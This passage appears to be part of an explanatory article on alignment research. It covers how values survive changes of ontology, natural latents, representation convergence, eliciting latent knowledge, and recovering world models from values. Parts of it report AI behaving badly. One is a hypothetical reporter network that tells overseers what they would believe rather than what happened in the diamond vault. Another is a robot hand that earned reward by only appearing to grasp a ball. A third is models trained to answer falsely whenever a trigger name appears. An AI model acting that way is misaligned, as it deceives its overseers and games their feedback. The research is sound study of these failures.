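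Surveys give some idea of which values survive a loss of faith. In *The amoral atheist* (2021), disbelievers endorsed values that hold groups together, such as loyalty and respect for authority, less than believers did, but the two groups differed little on values such as care and fairness. This is consistent with people who lose their faith keeping most of their values and dropping some that religion had supported. But the study compared different people, and those who care less about authority may find it easier to leave religion. It also relied on what people said about their own morality. To find out whether people translate old values or form new ones, researchers would have to measure the same people's moral values before and after they lost their faith.

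### Rescuing a utility function

Even good evidence about what people do wouldn't establish what they should do. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that our values should, by default, stay the same when we adopt a new theory of what things are made of. If something we valued turns out to be made of something else, we should value that instead.

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm. They then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because nothing is really warm, or they could conclude that warmth was this motion all along. Picturing bouncing particles doesn't produce warm feelings, but he thinks this is only because our emotions respond to the brain's built-in picture of the world.

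He admits that consistency alone doesn't favour his answer. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who valued the motion of particles. He appeals instead to people who are still confused, who are unlikely to think it sensible to end up caring about nothing.

Finding the nearest thing in the new ontology can also be a mistake. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that this fluid was what made warmth good. The nearest thing in modern physics might be electricity, but valuing electricity instead would be absurd. Yudkowsky would have this person return to the feelings they had about warmth before they adopted the theory. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness was whatever God commands could look for the nearest thing to a God, but Yudkowsky finds it more appealing for them to return to the moral feelings they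 had before the theory.

But going back can discard too much. People aren't born believing that all thinking beings should have rights, and Yudkowsky notes that Christian beliefs about souls seem to have helped produce opposition to slavery. Someone who threw out every moral belief with a false premise in its history might also lose the belief in these rights. Yudkowsky leaves open whether to keep explicit moral theories wherever possible, to distrust those that people reached by fragile reasoning, or to start again from intuition alone.

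Other researchers doubt that there is always something to rescue. Ngo describes someone who disapproves of betting and then learns that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. They can't avoid all such actions, so he thinks they would find it hard to keep caring about betting. He worries that many human values are rough rules of this sort. One commenter objected that betting means taking a high risk for a high reward, which still distinguishes it from buying groceries. This reply works for betting because the everyday category remains useful after the theory changes, but it wouldn't help with a concept that stopped being useful at any level.

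There may also be several ways to rescue a value. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme ontology change it can be really unclear what to do. Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives an example in which two people with almost the same values both object to coercion. Both come to see the mind as a collection of parts that put pressure on one another, for instance through guilt. One decides that the objection covers only the coercion of other people, while the other extends it to pressure within the mind and starts to give moral feelings less control.

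Carbon-14 poses the same kind of problem. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* suggests defining a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 would count. Another designer could exclude it, and physics wouldn't show that either definition was wrong. The article compares this to deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees once we think of a person as a collection of mental abilities, some of which chimpanzees share. People can draw on many other values to answer that, and a jeweller can reject radioactive diamonds because customers have to wear them. The maximiser's only goal is to have more diamond, so it has no other values to help it decide whether carbon-14 counts.

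## Can a concept in one model be found in another?

De Blanc's procedure finds the best available map between two models, even if the best one is poor. Many alignment researchers hope that good maps are common, because learners facing the same world form many of the same concepts. An AI's model would then contain something close to our concept of "well" or "diamond", and designers could attach the AI's goal to that concept.

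Everyday language gives some support to the idea that a concept in one model can be found in another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. A few examples fit countless possible meanings, so a baby must already have a short list of likely ones, roughly the same list that adults have. But two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask which variables are guaranteed to carry over from one model to another.

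### Natural latents

Their answer applies to observations that come in at least two parts, such as two batches of tosses of the same coin. They call a latent variable Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions. One is mediation, which means that once you know Λ, neither batch tells you anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. The other condition is redundancy, which means that you can work out Λ from either batch alone:

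Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent. You draw a coin and toss it in two batches. If you don't know which kind it is, heads in one batch make you expect heads in the other. Once you know the kind, one batch doesn't help you predict the other, so the kind of coin satisfies mediation.

Whether the kind of coin satisfies redundancy depends on the size of the batches. You can measure uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss and 0 is certainty. Before any tosses, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about the kind of coin. One toss leaves 0.47 bits, while ten tosses leave only about 0.003 on average. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent for two batches of ten, but not for two single tosses.

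Other variables meet only one of the conditions.

| Variable | Makes the batches independent | Can be worked out from either batch of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of coin | Yes | Almost always |
| The kind of coin and the year it was minted | Yes | No |
| The full record of one batch | Yes | No |
| Something that never varies | No | Yes |

A natural latent of a system contains just enough information to explain why the system's parts resemble each other, and all the information you could get from any single part, no matter which one you chose. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. You can estimate the temperature from any sizeable region of the gas and get almost the same answer. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about how molecules move in one region by observing a distant one.

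### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same two batches. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible observation, and that each has a latent variable that makes the batches independent. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

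To see why, suppose that Alice's variable is natural and that Bob knows the value of his own variable but is still unsure of hers. The batches are independent given Bob's variable, so the values of Alice's variable calculated from each batch are also independent. These two values must always agree, because both are equal to her variable, but two independent, uncertain quantities can't always agree. So if Bob knows his own variable, he can't be unsure of Alice's.

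The converse also holds. Given the full record of either batch, the two batches are independent, so Bob could use either record as his latent variable. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whichever record he uses, each batch alone must determine it.

The result still holds roughly when the conditions hold roughly. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, and the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. One latent variable is the coin's bias. The other is whether the first batch had more heads than tails. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first unless the bias is very close to a half, so seeing it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

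A concept that can be translated isn't necessarily a natural latent. The majority, for example, can be translated from the exact bias but isn't a natural latent. Knowing that most tosses landed heads doesn't tell you whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, and it doesn't fully explain why the two batches had similar numbers of heads.

An earlier version of the theory allowed a natural latent to contain random noise, as long as either batch alone gave as much information about it as both together. In 2026 Lorell obtained a proof, checked by the program Lean, that whenever such a noisy variable exists, a noise-free one also exists, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Others have since reduced this factor to below 100, which is still large. With a factor of 96, an initial error of 0.01 bits would allow an error of 0.96 bits, almost complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question.

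The friend's health shows how hard redundancy is to satisfy. With the probabilities from the earlier examples, an observer who hasn't seen her has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about her health. Seeing whether she smiles leaves 0.57 bits on average, so one look at her face is far from enough to determine her health. A month of meetings and a set of medical tests might each be enough in most cases. But both could miss an illness with no symptoms, which someone who cares about her would want to know about most of all.

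The assumption of equal predictions is also a problem, because people hope to use AI systems that predict better than they do. Small differences in prediction can sometimes break the guarantee. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. It doesn't limit how complicated the translation is or give a way to find it inside a neural network.

### Do large networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. A network represents each picture or caption as a list of numbers, or a point in a space. The lists from two networks can't be compared directly, so the researchers checked whether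 pictures that were close together in the vision model's space had captions that were close together in the language model's space. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on this measure.

One common measure is the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities between items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of these scores rise with a network's size even when the representations have no real similarity. Representations made up of more numbers score higher by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers get more chances at a high score.

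To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how high the best score still went. They repeated this many times and calculated

calibrated score = (real score − chance threshold) / (1 − chance threshold)

with a minimum of 0. Only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed the threshold. For example, a real score of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.125.

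Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 pictures with text. The correlation between a language model's score and its capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity and from 0.89 to 0.39 for another, but it stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.

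*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the others cover the whole space and depend on exact numbers. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole space but ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all 1,024 items using the 1,023 links with the shortest total length, then calculates the share of links that both networks have in common.

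After calibration, this measure also rose with the networks' capability, and its correlation with the neighbour measure across the 204 pairs was 0.97. The convergence is therefore not only local. You et al. then gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the two networks, and gradually made this rule stricter.

| Strictness setting | Credit for a link 10% longer in one network | Neighbour agreement that remained | Agreement on links across the whole space that remained |
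|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement has to fall as the rule gets stricter, so the fall alone proves little. But the advantage of more capable networks also shrank, which the stricter rule did not make inevitable. Networks seem to converge on which things are related, but much less on how closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the evidence from shared neighbours supports a much weaker kind of agreement than the one proposed in the original hypothesis.

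Similar representations in two networks are some evidence that the networks would agree on clear cases of a concept used in a goal, but they don't show whether the networks would agree on borderline ones. Two networks might both represent a carbon-14 diamond as similar to ordinary diamonds, but this wouldn't show whether both classify it as a diamond. The networks also learned from pictures and text that people made and selected, so they may have converged partly on people's concepts rather than on the structure of the world. An AI that learned from its own experiments might form different concepts. An agent needs a model that predicts the effects of actions to pursue a goal, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored.

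### The reporter that predicts what people believe

Even if an AI's model contains the right concept, people still have to access it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. To do this well, it presumably keeps track of the diamond itself. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI's model may represent the theft, but people who watch the video will think the diamond is safe.

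An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra network that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter is trained to match the correct answers people provide for many cases they can judge. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator finds the AI's own variable for the diamond and reports its value, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

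| What happened | What the video shows | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief left a photograph | A diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the top two rows, both reporters score perfectly. Adding cases like the bottom row makes training favour the simulator, because people label them wrongly. Suppose there are 10,000 training questions and people get 50 of them wrong. The simulator agrees with all 10,000 labels, and the translator with only 9,950. The same difficulty arises with the assistant whose reward could attach to helping or to approval, but here it affects the tool that people would use to check.

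*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a similar case from a real experiment in 2017. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and gave feedback on its behaviour. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people rewarded it because it looked as if it was holding the ball.

Designers could try to favour the translator by penalising complicated reporters. This works if the AI represents the diamond much as people do, because the translator then only has to read off one variable. But if the AI's ontology is very different, the translator may be complicated, and the penalty may favour a simulator that reuses a good model of people the AI already contains. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. They considered many proposals, including penalties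 for slow reporters and for inconsistent answers, and for each one described a possible AI that would make it fail.

Natural latents don't remove this difficulty. Redundancy requires each part of the observations to determine the concept, so a person who reasoned well from those observations could work out its value. A translator and a good enough simulator would then give the same answer. The vault case is hard because the video doesn't determine whether the diamond is there.

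### Attempts to find the translator

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for signs of truth in language models' internal activity without relying on human answers. They searched for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth should. Reading answers from this feature was, on average, slightly more accurate than asking the models directly. But in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many features other than truth also pass this test. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the text, the method often found that opinion instead of the right answer, which is the same kind of mistake a human simulator would make.

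Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained probes on the models' internal activity for questions without Bob, which the models answered truthfully. On questions with Bob, the best probe recovered 89 per cent of the accuracy lost to the models' wrong answers, and 75 per cent when those questions were harder than the ones it had learned from. Accuracy here means how well true statements were ranked above false ones. This is good evidence that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give, and that a simple probe can sometimes find it. But the experimenters knew all the answers and had trained the models to answer correctly whenever the name was absent.

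The probes that Prasad and colleagues used as rewards also detected information that the model didn't put into words, but a stronger model had to check the answers used to train them. None of these experiments rules out a simulator for questions that nobody can check.

Another approach is to build an AI whose knowledge has to pass through text that people can read. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this for text-based games in *Textual Belief States for World Models*. Their language model writes down the current state of the game as a list of facts, then predicts the next state and observation using only that list and the player's action. If the model could also see the game's history, it could write the same useless list every time and still predict perfectly, so accurate predictions would not be evidence that the list was any good.

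With the restriction, accurate predictions show that the list contains what the model needs to predict the next observation. The restricted models' lists matched the games' true states up to 57 per cent better than those of unrestricted models, while their predictions one step ahead were about as accurate. Their advantage in prediction grew from 5 per cent at one step to 80 per cent at nine.

In the vault example, an AI like this would have to record the photograph in its list if the photograph affected what the camera would show next, but it might use words that don't have their usual meaning. Gao and colleagues had access to the complete state of each game, so in their main experiments they were able to limit the lists to terms that matched the games' own descriptions, but nobody has such a vocabulary for the real world.

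### When feedback determines a person's goal

Lang and Forré start from the person's side. They assume that people care about certain features of what happens, and that feedback depends on which features people believe are present. In their formalism, a trajectory ξ is a complete record of what the AI did and what happened. The person's ontology assigns each trajectory a strength for every feature. If λᵢ(ξ) is the strength of feature i and Rᵢ is how much the person likes it, the trajectory's true worth to the person is

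G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ)Rᵢ

The person sees only an observation o, such as a video, and believes that feature i is present with strength εᵢ(o). Their feedback is therefore

F(o) = Σ εᵢ(o)Rᵢ

The aim is to find G from F. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories, and four features determine how much she enjoys them.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
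|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 show that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to her and moral lessons are worth −1, since 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. Stories 1 and 3 then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she will like any other story.

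More generally, feedback determines the goal if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person believed they saw. This condition is also necessary when nothing is known beforehand about what the person likes. Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. For example, if we know that a child's liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons, she doesn't need to rate story 3.

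The method can fail when people miss something. Suppose a programmer gives valid code 2 points and takes off 5 for a security hole. An AI submits valid code with a hole, and the programmer misses the hole and gives the code 2 points. If a system assumes the programmer saw everything, it will infer that holes don't matter. If it accounts for the missed hole, it will treat the rating as evidence about valid code alone, and the feedback so far will give it no evidence of whether the programmer dislikes holes or likes them.

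Now suppose the programmer notices a hole in another valid program and gives it −3. The system with the correct model of the programmer's beliefs can infer that a hole lowers a rating by 5 points. The system that assumes the programmer always sees everything has two programs with the same features but ratings of 2 and −3. If it finds the closest fit to both, it will infer that a hole lowers a rating by only 2.5 points. A correct model of someone's beliefs can therefore make up for some of their mistakes.

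But this requires information about which features the person cares about, which ones they believed were present, and which were really there. To determine which were really there, the system has to recognise a hidden security hole as an instance of the concept the person cares about, which is what a direct translator would do in the vault. So the formalism shows what people could learn with such a translator, but doesn't provide one.

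Lang and Forré partly relax this requirement. The system can use a different set of features if some linear formula converts them into the person's features, both for what happened and for what the person believed. Nobody has to know the formula. They suggest taking these features from a large AI model's internal activity, where researchers have found many that people can interpret. A larger set is more likely to cover everything the person cares about, but it leaves more possible goals to rule out. If 10,000 features can vary independently, a system with no prior knowledge needs at least 10,000 ratings to learn what each is worth. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave experiments to future work.

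### Recovering a world model from values

If people could work out an agent's world model from what it values, they might not need to search its internal activity for concepts. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can sometimes work out a world model from the values of agents that have no explicit one. These agents learn only how much future reward to expect from each action in each state, for each of several goals.

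An action's value depends on where the action leads:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

Q is the value of action a in state s for goal g, and P is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The bracketed term is the immediate reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of what follows. Ordinary learning finds Q from experience of the world. Letcher and colleagues instead take Q and the rewards as known and look for the P that fits them.

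An agent's value for an action under a single goal may fit several expectations about where the action leads. Suppose pressing a button takes the agent to room A, B or C, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 for its goal. If the agent values pressing the button at 0.5, it may be certain of reaching B, or it may expect A or C with equal probability. Now suppose it has also learned a second goal, for which only B is worth anything. If it values pressing the button at 0 for that goal, it doesn't expect to reach B, so it must expect A or C with equal probability.

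Letcher and colleagues prove that in a world with a finite number of states, researchers can recover a world model from an agent's values for as many goals as there are states, for almost any choice of rewards. A single goal is usually enough if actions have no random effects, but not in general, even if researchers know the agent's values for every possible way of behaving and every discount factor. If the agent's values are inaccurate, the recovered model describes what the agent implicitly expects, which may differ from how the world works.

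Their experiments needed fewer goals than the theory suggests. One agent learned to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to four positions. The researchers extracted a very accurate world model from the agent's value estimates, even though the estimates themselves were quite inaccurate. A new policy trained entirely inside this model performed almost as well as the best possible one, even at turning the joints at a chosen speed, which was never one of the original agent's goals.

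An equation connects the world model and the values, but it doesn't give us a way to find out what people value. Letcher and colleagues know the reward for each goal, but we don't know a person's rewards. If both the world model and the rewards are unknown, many combinations of the two fit the same values. Someone who values a lottery ticket at 0.5 may think it has a 50 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1 to them, or be certain that it will win a prize worth 0.5.

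Asking people about goals they don't have might help separate their beliefs from their wants. A person who never goes fishing may still be able to estimate their chance of catching a fish at different places on a river. With enough of these estimates, researchers could learn something about the person's world model and use it to interpret their actual choices. But people would have to give accurate, honest estimates for many goals, and their choices might still fit several accounts of what they want.

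The method also takes the list of states as given. It can recover how an agent expects one state to follow another, but not which latent variables the agent uses to describe those states. If researchers studied the expectations of someone who believes in ghosts, but described states only in terms of atoms, they would never find that person's variable for ghosts. The result also doesn't cover agents that can't observe the full state, which includes all people.

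In another experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained two agents to drive a simulated car in a valley, one with only position goals and the other with only speed goals. The world models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics, so the agents shared most of their errors. This is some of the best evidence that learners with different goals can arrive at the same model. Nobody could have told from the recovered models alone which agent had the position goals.
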